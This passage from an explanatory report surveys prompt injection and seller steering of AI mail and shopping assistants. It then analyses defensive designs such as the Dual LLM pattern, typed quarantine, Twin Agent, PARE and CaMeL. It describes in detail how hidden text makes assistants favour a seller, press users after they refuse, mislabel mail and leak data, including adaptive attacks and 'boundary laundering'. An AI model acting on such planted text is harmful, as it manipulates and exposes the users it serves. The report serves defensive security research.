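Another experiment allowed up to five exchanges between assistant and user. Its 25 tasks involved requests the user had reasons to refuse, such as to attend an event or take on unpaid work. The hidden text also looked like a preference the user had saved, so the assistant could mistake the seller's wishes for the user's.

With GPT-5 in both roles, the assistant supported the outsider's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32% without the hidden text. After the user resisted, its next reply still supported the goal 31.3% of the time, up from 20.8%. Full approvals rose from 2 to 6 out of 25 conversations. Among the other four pairs of models, full approvals rose in two, fell in one and stayed at zero in one. Across all five pairs, they rose from 5 to 12 out of 125 conversations.

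One of the requests came from a software company that wanted to publish a user's private thank-you message as a testimonial. When the user declined, the steered assistant suggested giving only a first name and asked the user to reconsider. It prepared the refusal only after the user declined a second time.

### Labels, summaries and drafts

Suppose the owner of the morning-mail assistant needs a hotel for a team meeting, and three hotels send quotes overnight. One quote contains steering text. The assistant might label that quote urgent and say the others can wait. Its summary might mention that the hotel has step-free access, which a colleague needs according to an old email. The assistant might also draft a reply accepting the quote. Wang and colleagues did not test email, but each of these outputs corresponds to something they did test.

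A biased label can hide a message, so the user may book the first hotel before seeing that another was cheaper. Evidence from medicine suggests that people rely heavily on suggested categories. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

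The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Months of accurate labels could give users the same reason to trust an email assistant. The radiologists had the image in front of them, but a user who believes a message can wait may not open it. Users may also keep repeating an assistant's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people repeated a biased system's errors after its help had ended.

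Even without a seller's interference, models shift the tone of what they summarize, which changes how users see the message. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that models changed the sentiment of the source in about 26% of cases. In the same research, people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary of a review and 52% of the time after reading the original, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The difference probably overstates the usual effect, because only 70 people took part and the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in tone. *Soft Deception by Design* found that real summaries of hotel reviews inflated sentiment most for lower-rated hotels and those with few reviews.

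A prefilled reply makes acceptance the default, since the user can send it with one tap but changing it takes work. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favored one side changed both what they wrote and what they later said they believed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people. People already use AI autocomplete in everyday tools such as Gmail and Google Docs, which study author Sterling Williams-Ceci gives as one reason for the research in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

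Personalization may make this influence harder to notice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that when AI text draws on a writer's own tone and experiences, the text's framing becomes part of the writer's reasoning, though the study could not establish cause and effect.

These experiments involved opinions, and such influence may matter little in a banal email, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Users also don't accept every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, clinicians made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. But clinicians are responsible for what they tell patients, and someone clearing forty messages before work may read less carefully.

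A draft reply can also turn an alignment cost into a security cost. In the study, personal reasons appeared only in the proposal to the user. If the assistant repeats them in a draft to the hotel and the user sends it, the hotel could learn about the colleague's mobility problem.

### Companies that already try to bias assistants

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents attempts by real companies to steer assistants' recommendations. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, each meant to make an assistant remember the company favorably. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. They typically put the prompt behind a button that offered to summarize a web page. As in the SearchLeak attack on Copilot, clicking the button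 opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in.

Microsoft did not report how many assistants changed their advice. Success varied between products, and several attempts that had worked earlier no longer did. An assistant that only read an email containing such a link would not run the prompt, because the prompt runs only when someone clicks the link. However, instructions hidden in the email itself could alter the assistant's memory, as they did in tests on OpenClaw.

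Sellers can also influence an assistant without giving it instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), one model rewrote a product's description to appeal to a second model acting as the shopper. It was not allowed to invent features or add irrelevant keywords, yet rewording alone could increase the product's share of purchases. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues applied principles of human psychology to product descriptions, and they argue that such changes are hard to detect. Like the forum posts, these descriptions contain no command for a filter to find, and a rule against such wording would be hard to write because sellers are entitled to make their products sound attractive.

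### Whether real people would follow the advice

All the users in the steering study were models rather than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues also found, in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

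The exact rates in the steering study are therefore weak evidence about real buyers. The direction of the effect is more credible, because the simulated users did refuse bad offers. With neutral text and GPT-5 as the assistant, none chose the weakest product, and in the repeated test they rejected every setup that did not fit.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar effect in an experiment with people. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalog and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine moved the sponsored books up its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, 61.2%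 did.

That comparison also shows how a persuasive assistant differs from advertising, which already persuades people. Prominent placement, which much online advertising relies on, had little effect here, while persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the rate. The tactics most strongly associated with success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. An ordinary advertisement can praise its own product, but it doesn't control how the buyer hears about competing products. In the hotel example, the user might read a warm paragraph about one quote and a dull line about each of the others.

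Only 22.3% of the participants the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. With an upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop. Warnings can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found, in an experiment with 2,144 people, that ChatGPT was less persuasive after participants read that it was biased toward the other party. But an operator can warn users only about bias it knows of, and it is usually unaware when an outside seller has steered the assistant.

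The damage in the book experiment was modest. About the same share of people in every condition kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar, and learning about the promotion lowered that share by only about five percentage points. But sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, whereas the steering study included products that were worse and cost more.

Salvi and colleagues tested real people, but they told the chatbot to sell, so they did not show that an outsider could give it that goal. Wang and colleagues showed that an outsider could, but only with simulated buyers. They did not test defenses, and a newer model might ignore their text more often. OpenAI's email test of its dots does not resolve these uncertainties, because it did not include attacks meant to gain a better place in a summary.

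### Why checks on actions miss misleading text

An action check determines whether the assistant may take a step, such as emailing a certain address. In the hotel example, the assistant reads the mail, adds labels, writes a summary and saves a draft, as its user asked. A log of its tool calls could look the same with or without the hotel's steering text, because only the wording of the summary and draft would differ.

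*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) states that its defense, Baya, protects against control-flow hijacking, in which untrusted text adds steps to the agent's task, but not against outcome manipulation, in which the text changes a value or a choice within steps the task already allows. In the paper's example, a seller's text makes an agent buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user requested. Narisetty and colleagues similarly distinguish content failures, in which a chatbot says something harmful, from authorization failures, in which an agent does something harmful. The defenses they compare target the agent's actions.

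Asking the user to approve each action doesn't help much either, because the seller is trying to win that approval. When the user accepts the hotel's quote, they authorize the booking, even though the hotel influenced the summary they relied on.

An assistant cannot compare quotes without letting sellers' text affect its recommendation. A more practical safeguard than forbidding this would be to show the user some facts that the model has not rephrased. In the steering study, the listed prices and features stayed accurate, so the original records still showed the weaker product's disadvantages. Ordinary software could copy the price, dates and cancellation terms from each hotel's booking form into a table beside the summary, and the user might then notice that the recommended hotel cost more. This would be harder with quotes written as free text, and a table of prices would not reveal that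 the assistant had ranked an important message last.

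## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Ordinary software can keep untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as one that sends email, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Willison assumed that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment.

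A conventional program, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between the two models. When the user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the output as VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. A hostile email can make the quarantined model write anything, but the privileged model, which has the tools, never reads the result.

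Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and then pass that answer to the privileged model.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets text through undoes it. A hijacked summary could also persuade the user to paste encoded data into an attacker's website. Two years later, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described another flaw, which CaMeL's designers had found. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person without having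 read anything hostile. (CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value came from.)

### Limiting what reading can cause

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that apply this principle, including the Dual LLM pattern.

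In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send the day's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that person. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The code-then-execute pattern, which CaMeL uses, replaces the list with a program.

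In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Another step then combines the answers, so a hostile document can falsify only its own answer. The remaining two patterns are less useful for incoming mail. One lets a model choose among preset actions but never shows it the results, and the other removes the user's prompt from the context to guard against hostile users.

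Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They thought it very unlikely that the assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, so a fixed plan would make it only slightly less useful. That is reasonable for their examples, in which the user gives a command such as telling regular collaborators about a vacation, but not for the morning-mail assistant, whose standing instruction makes its actions depend on what the mail contains. Its plan needs branches, such as preparing a calendar entry if a message contains a meeting request and drafting a reply if it contains a question. Something derived from the stranger's message must therefore reach the part of the system that acts.

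A single model can avoid this problem by giving up its tools when it starts to read untrusted content. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyzes this arrangement with machine-checked proofs. The paper compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing the imaginary one would not. An agent meets this standard if, by its first untrusted read, it has permanently lost every tool an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes each injection makes a single call, and it covers leaks but not other harm, such as a false appointment.

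"Never" is a hard condition to meet for an agent that runs every day. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent works in a loop and regains its sending tool with each day's report, while an attacker's earlier email is still in its context. The model then obeys the old email and sends out the new report. Starting each round with an empty context prevents the leak. For the morning-mail assistant, Tuesday's run must not inherit Monday's messages. This is also a reason not to run background checks in a long shared session, which is OpenClaw's default.

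### Measuring what crosses the boundary

If the assistant is split in two, its security depends on what the quarantined reading model can pass to the acting model. When handling the morning mail, the reading model could read each message separately and return a label, a meeting time and a short summary. A choice among *N* equally likely values carries log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

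| What the quarantined model returns | Possible values | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "urgent" or "can wait" | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A half-hour slot in the next two weeks, with 16 slots a day | 224 | 7.8 bits |
| A summary of 600 characters | Any text | About 600 bits |

The figure for the summary assumes one bit per character, a rough estimate for ordinary English, in which many letters are predictable. But an attacker does not have to write ordinary English, and 600 characters chosen freely from the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard could carry nearly 4,000 bits.

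An instruction to forward a particular thread to a particular address has to identify both, which takes more than 2.3 bits. The developer also wrote the five labels in advance, so the attacker can only choose among them. An attacker who sends a hundred messages controls about 230 bits of labels, but the extra bits don't help as long as the program files each label with its own message and never reads the labels together as text.

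*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) turns this idea into a general rule. The quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed set, none of which can express a command. The design also caps the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

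One of the test agents arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns the times the other person suggested, choosing each from a set of allowed slots. It also writes a description of the meeting, which the privileged model cannot read. The privileged model compares the slots with the user's calendar and decides whether to reply or book. If it replies, another model that has not seen the thread writes the email. If it books, the program inserts the description into the calendar entry. No attack succeeded against this agent or two others, one that shops and one that fixes software bugs.

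The description could still cause trouble later, because it is a stranger's text and is now in the user's calendar, which the privileged model is allowed to read. When the assistant arranges the next meeting, it could read the hidden instruction there, much as Gemini did in the invitation attacks. To prevent this, the calendar has to record which parts of an entry came from outside, and the program has to hide those parts from the privileged model every time.

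### The wrong value from an allowed list

A narrow channel keeps an attacker from writing new instructions, but the attacker can still cause the wrong value to be sent. A seller can get its own message labeled "urgent", and a stranger can propose a time that takes up the user's only free afternoon. The harm does not depend on how many bits the channel carries. If an assistant had paid invoices whenever the quarantined model returned "yes" for genuine, a single wrong bit could have led it to pay one of the $88,000 invoices sent to financial controllers in October.

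Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from the attacks they defend against, although their shopping agent resists some of it. The quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent uses the median of each score, which one hostile review among many hardly moves. The morning-mail assistant lacks this protection because each message gets only one label.

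Reading each message separately at least limits the damage to that message's own label. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) accept a similar limit for their design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, where injected text may still lead the model to make unsafe suggestions but cannot cause an action that the rules forbid.

### Untrusted Content Masking: answers of a fixed type

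*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) applies typed answers to agents that use websites. The system replaces every part of a page that the site's owner cannot vouch for, such as comments and reviews, with a numbered placeholder. The agent can still see the menus, buttons and layout. When it needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list. The system rejects any answer of the wrong type.

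Jacob and colleagues fixed the questions in advance, whereas this agent writes its own as it works. This makes the system more flexible, but an agent could use a series of questions to spell out hidden text letter by letter. The program therefore allows at most five questions about each hidden element and ten options in each list. Five choices from ten options carry about 17 bits in total. Answers that are numbers or dates can carry more, depending on the range.

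The researchers built ten websites, including an email site, with ten tasks each. Half the tasks required hidden content. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real website for software projects, the models could not complete four of 41 kinds of task, all of which required free text such as a person's name or email address. The researchers made these tasks possible by letting the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first.

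In a separate test with 12 attacks on GitLab, 17% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 8% against one with a warning in its prompt, and none against the masked one. With so few attacks, the first two rates are uncertain. The zero is more reliable because it follows from the design, provided that every untrusted element is hidden. When the researchers deliberately left one hostile element visible, 6% of attacks succeeded. Deciding what to hide should be easier in an email program than on most websites, because the program can identify which fields the sender wrote.

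Nikolić and colleagues also had a model play an attacker who controlled every answer, to look for harm that well-typed but false answers could cause. Most of the attacks it found would only have made the agent fail, but two affected security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project. The agent cannot read the project names, so it goes down the list asking whether each is the right one and stops at the first "yes". A false "yes" leads it to give the colleague access to the wrong project. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

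The same weakness could affect mail. If the user wants to answer Alice about lunch and the agent uses a model to check whether each hidden message is from Alice, an impostor's message might produce the first "yes". Ordinary code could do better than a model by comparing the sender's address with the user's contacts.

### Twin Agent: short hints

Typed answers require the developer or the agent to know what to ask. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows short free text across the boundary. Its Explore Agent reads everything but cannot take real actions. Its Safe Agent has the tools but does not see untrusted content. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Hints are limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. Because the Explore Agent knows what the Safe Agent already has, the hint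 only needs to supply what is missing. Another model checks each hint for signs of an injection.

| Test and model | Defense | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
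| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | None | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

In the bug-fixing tests, an agent that could learn nothing from the bug report fixed no bugs, while one that received a few words of hints did as well as an undefended agent.

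In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the share completed fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 to 14 of 21 tasks. Gains in the travel, banking and workspace tasks offset this, and the overall total rose by one task out of 97. The paper does not explain the drop. Many Slack tasks involve passing on what someone else wrote, which may not fit in 200 characters. In the workspace tasks, which are the closest to the morning mail, the share completed rose slightly from 65.0% to 67.5%, and attack success fell from 23.6% to zero.

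Those were standard attacks, not tailored to the defense. For an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent, Hu and colleagues first optimized 20 short hostile hints, then wrote an injection that made the Explore Agent copy them word for word every time. In 57 of 232 tasks, at least one hostile hint got past the check, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent carried out the attack. When the researchers repeated the 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again, so they attribute the 11 successes to chance. Chance successes still matter for an assistant that reads mail every night, because the attacker can send the message again.

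Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no formal guarantee. It rests on the assumption that hijacking a strong model takes a long text. In their tests, longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more likely to succeed. Limiting the length of each hint also does not limit their total length. At one bit per character, twenty hints of 100 characters carry 2,000 bits, more than three of the 600-character summaries.

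The assumption may be weaker for email than for software. Instructions to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one look out of place in a bug fix, and the Safe Agent can compare a hint with the code in front of it. In an office, a harmful request can be short and ordinary. "Please forward this to accounts" has 31 characters, and the Safe Agent could not check whether the email should be forwarded, because it would not have seen it. The adaptive attack covered only software tasks, so the zero in the workspace tasks does not settle whether the assumption holds for email.

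### PARE: asking the user before acting

In PARE, the simulated phone that Nathani and colleagues built, a proactive assistant is an observer with read-only access until the user accepts a proposal. It then becomes an executor with full access to every app. Nathani and colleagues designed this separation to preserve the user's control. They did not present it as a defense against injection or test it against attacks, so what follows is an analysis of how the design would behave under attack.

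The separation protects the user until they accept a proposal. A hostile email can influence what the observer proposes, but it cannot make the observer send or delete anything. This holds only if the read-only tools make no outside requests and the screen that displays the proposal loads no images. Otherwise, a proposal could leak data the way Copilot's answers did.

Once the user accepts, an attacker's text can reach the executor by two routes. One is the proposal, which is free text with no stated length limit. The observer is instructed to state exactly what it will do and include all relevant details. When the user accepts, the proposal becomes the executor's initial task, so words that came from a stranger take the place of the user's own request. For example, an email might say that a supplier has a new bank account, and the observer might propose saving the new number and confirming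 the change. The executor would have no basis for rejecting a task that the user had approved. Long proposals are plausible. In the steering study, proposals that matched a seller's product to the user's situation averaged 338 words, or about 2,000 bits by the same rough measure.

The other route works even when the proposal contains nothing hostile. The executor is instructed to look for missing information with its tools before asking the user. If the user accepts a proposal to answer Bob about a meeting, the executor will probably open Bob's email to check the details. The full email, including any hidden instruction, is then in the context of a model that can use every app. PARE controls when the agent can act but not what the acting agent reads. An attacker would do best to send an email that leads to a sensible proposal, which the user is more likely to accept.

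The user is a weak check on either route, since they may have seen only the notification for an email that the observer read in full. Simulated users accepted 78.2% of the proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models that completed the most tasks (about 42% each). In 17.8% of cases, they looked for more information before deciding, for example by opening the email. Acceptance also varied with the model playing the user. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude accepted about half of the same assistant's proposals, while two other models accepted about 80%. These simulated users were judging whether proposals were helpful and were not checking for tampering.

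Dongol shows why the wording of an approval matters. In one example, the user reviews and approves a reply, but the program records only that the agent may send one message. The agent then follows an injected instruction and uses the approval to send private data, so the user's reply never goes out. When the approval instead covers the exact text of the reply, the attacker learns nothing from the messages it receives, except perhaps a little from their precise timing. Accepting a PARE proposal grants more than permission to send one message, because it lets the executor choose its own steps across all the apps. Dongol's proofs do not apply to such an agent, since they require a plan fixed before any untrusted content is read.

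A safer version of PARE would show the user the actual recipient, text and time, and have ordinary code carry out exactly that. This works for a single reply, but many of PARE's tasks involve several apps, and the executor may take up to ten steps each time it runs. A user who had to approve every step in advance would be doing much of the assistant's work.

### Labeling, summarizing and prefilling

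None of the three designs' researchers tested an overnight run of mail, but their designs can be applied to its three chores.

| Design | Labeling | Summarizing | Prefilling | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | A sender can falsify only the answers about their own message | The agent cannot use free text unless the user approves it | Safe from new instructions for dates, times and amounts, but the values may be false | Some tasks that need a sender's exact words; up to 1.84 times the cost |
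| Twin Agent | Resisted most attacks in other tasks, with no guarantee | The Safe Agent can summarize only what fits in the hints | A hint can carry a harmful request | About a quarter of the Slack tasks it could do before; about twice the cost in bug-fixing tests |
| PARE | Nothing changes until the user accepts | Not protected, because the observer writes from the full messages | Not protected once the user accepts | A decision for every proposal |

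Labeling suits Untrusted Content Masking well. The agent can have a new copy of the quarantined model choose one of five labels for each message. A privileged model is hardly necessary, since a few lines of code could apply the label. In PARE, applying a label changes the mailbox, so the user would have to accept it first, perhaps in one proposal for the whole batch.

Summaries are harder to handle with Untrusted Content Masking. Before a text answer can reach the agent, the user has to review the question, the proposed answer and the hidden content it came from. If the user has to look at all forty emails to approve their summaries, the summaries save little work. Willison's references avoid this problem because the controller can show the user a summary without the privileged model reading it. The summary then can't trigger any tools, as long as the program removes links and images, but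 it can still misrepresent the email.

The map-reduce pattern would summarize each of the forty emails separately and have ordinary code put the summaries in a list, so that one hostile email could not distort the summary of the others. The list would leave out connections between messages, such as an airline delay that makes it impossible to attend a meeting a client has just confirmed.

Prefilling is the hardest to protect, because a useful reply combines the stranger's question with the user's private information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a quarantined model drafts the reply, hostile text can make it hide sensitive data in the draft using invisible characters. The model has no tools to send the data itself, but the user sends it by approving the draft. Code can strip out these characters, but it cannot detect whether a visible sentence reveals too much.

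The calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built keeps the stranger's words away from the model that writes the reply, which needs only a few time slots. But a client might ask for the March sales figures without the returns, in the format their accountant prefers, and a list of labels prepared in advance probably won't cover that request. The assistant can then either pass the request on as free text, with the risk that entails, or leave the reply for the user to write.

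## CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Typed answers and short hints limit how much information from a hostile email reaches the model that acts, but the email can still supply a wrong value, such as a false address. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", addresses this by recording where each value came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced this Google DeepMind system. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) described it as an important advance, and Willison called it the first defense he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees.

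### From a request to a checked program

A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It turns the request into a complete short program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any mail. The program can call tools and use a quarantined model to extract information, such as a date, from a text. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model has no tools, and the privileged model never receives its answers.

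An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their sources and restrictions. So if the quarantined model finds an address in a stranger's email, the interpreter treats the address as coming from that email.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that examines the tool, the values it would receive and their tags, and then allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. If the policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

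The split also has a privacy benefit. Finding an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the user's requests but none of the mail.

### One request from the morning mail

Suppose the user reads the morning summary and types a request: "Maya forwarded a note from our accountant. Send the March sales report to the address in it." The privileged model might write this program:

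```
note    = latest_email(sender="Maya")
address = quarantined_model("Which address does the accountant give?",
                            note, answer_type=EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("March sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

Suppose an outsider hid text in the note, and Maya forwarded the note without noticing. The program stays the same, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the note.

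| Value or step | What the tag records | Ordinary note | Hostile note |
|---|---|---|---|
| `note` | Source: Maya's email | The accountant's request | The same request with hidden text |
| `address` | Source: Maya's email, through the quarantined model | The accountant's address | The outsider's address |
| `report` | Readers: the finance team and the accountant | The sales report | The sales report |
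| `send_email` | | The accountant may read the report, so the program sends it | The outsider may not read it, so the interpreter stops and asks the user |

The plain Dual LLM pattern would have sent the report to the outsider. The attacker added no step to the plan, and the false address is a valid email address, so checking its type would not help. CaMeL stops the email because it checks the address against the report's permitted readers.

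However, the policy checks only whether the recipient is allowed to read the report, not whether the recipient is the accountant. If the hidden text had supplied the address of someone on the finance team, the interpreter would have sent that person the report without asking. If nobody had listed the accountant as a reader, the interpreter would have stopped the user's real request too. Someone has to write these policies and keep them current. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to think through and worries about asking ordinary users to do it.

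### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) states the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An email can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch. The second is that the system applies its security policies to every tool call, so a system with no policies provides only the first.

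The first part holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, as long as the interpreter works and the user's request is honest. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker might trick a user into entering a harmful request, which CaMeL would treat as trusted.

The second part is only as good as the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 23.1% against CaMeL in its normal configuration, and never against CaMeL in its strict configuration. The testers had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user. A filter trained to detect injections caught none of the 108 attacks. The paper attributes the strict result to precise policies, but says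 complete policies are much harder to write for real use.

CaMeL's designers also found side channels, through which an observer can infer a secret from how a program behaves. Tallam and Miller describe leaks through the number of times a program repeats a step, whether it stops with an error, and how long it takes. An error may reveal only one bit per run, but an attacker who can see the program's behavior from outside can observe many runs of an assistant that works every night. Limiting repetition and handling errors uniformly reduce such leaks. Neither these measures nor the policies stop a summary from misleading its reader.

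### Lost tasks and extra tokens

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL solved 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a difference of about seven tasks. The first version of the paper reported 67%, a figure that Tallam and Miller and others still quote. The later version replaced that figure, which did not come from a stricter setting.

Tallam and Miller blame many of the failures behind the 67% on treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. Planning is also difficult because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs a description of the format in advance. Both the original tests and those by Peters-Gill and colleagues required fuller tool descriptions for this reason.

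CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defense, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Some later re-tests found much larger drawbacks. CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks in *SecureClaw* (2026) and took roughly 7 to 14 times as long as an undefended agent in *AttriGuard* (2026).

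CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models, but the loss is still substantial. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, where a central agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

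Stronger models also resist more attacks without a defense. In a second benchmark, undefended GPT-5.5 followed none of the injections in 949 attempts. For that model, the benchmark could measure CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit, which would come from stopping attacks that the benchmark did not include.

### When an email starts the run

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request is trusted. When an incoming email triggers the assistant, the only new text is the email. If the software passed that email to the privileged model as a request, the sender would in effect write the program. CaMeL would then run the program as if the user had asked for it, and only the policies would limit the damage.

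Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure between agents. They asked a central agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It delegated the work to a database agent and a messaging agent, and all three used CaMeL. A hostile instruction in the database had no effect on the central and database agents' programs, but the central agent included the resulting summary, which carried the instruction, in its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and planned an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

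The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They prove that if agents can freely pass results to one another, any system with more than one agent and an untrusted tool can be exposed to this problem by some request. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries values from tools with their tags attached, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see them. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent came from boundary laundering.

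An ambient assistant could use the same separation. When an email arrived, the planner would receive only a signal that message number 4,812 had come in, while the subject and text stayed in the data channel. The planner would have to get its task from elsewhere, most obviously from the standing instruction.

### Writing the plan once

The privileged model could write the program when the user first gives the instruction to sort the mail and prepare replies, and the interpreter could run the same program every morning:

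```
every day at 06:00:
  for message in overnight_mail():
    kind = quarantined_model("What kind of message is this?", message,
                answer_type=[meeting, question, bill, other])
    add_label(message, kind)
    if kind == meeting:
      slot = quarantined_model("What time does it propose?", message,
                  answer_type=TimeSlot)
      propose_calendar_entry(slot)
    if kind == question:
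      reply = quarantined_model("Draft an answer", message, free_times())
      save_draft(to=sender_of(message), body=reply)
```

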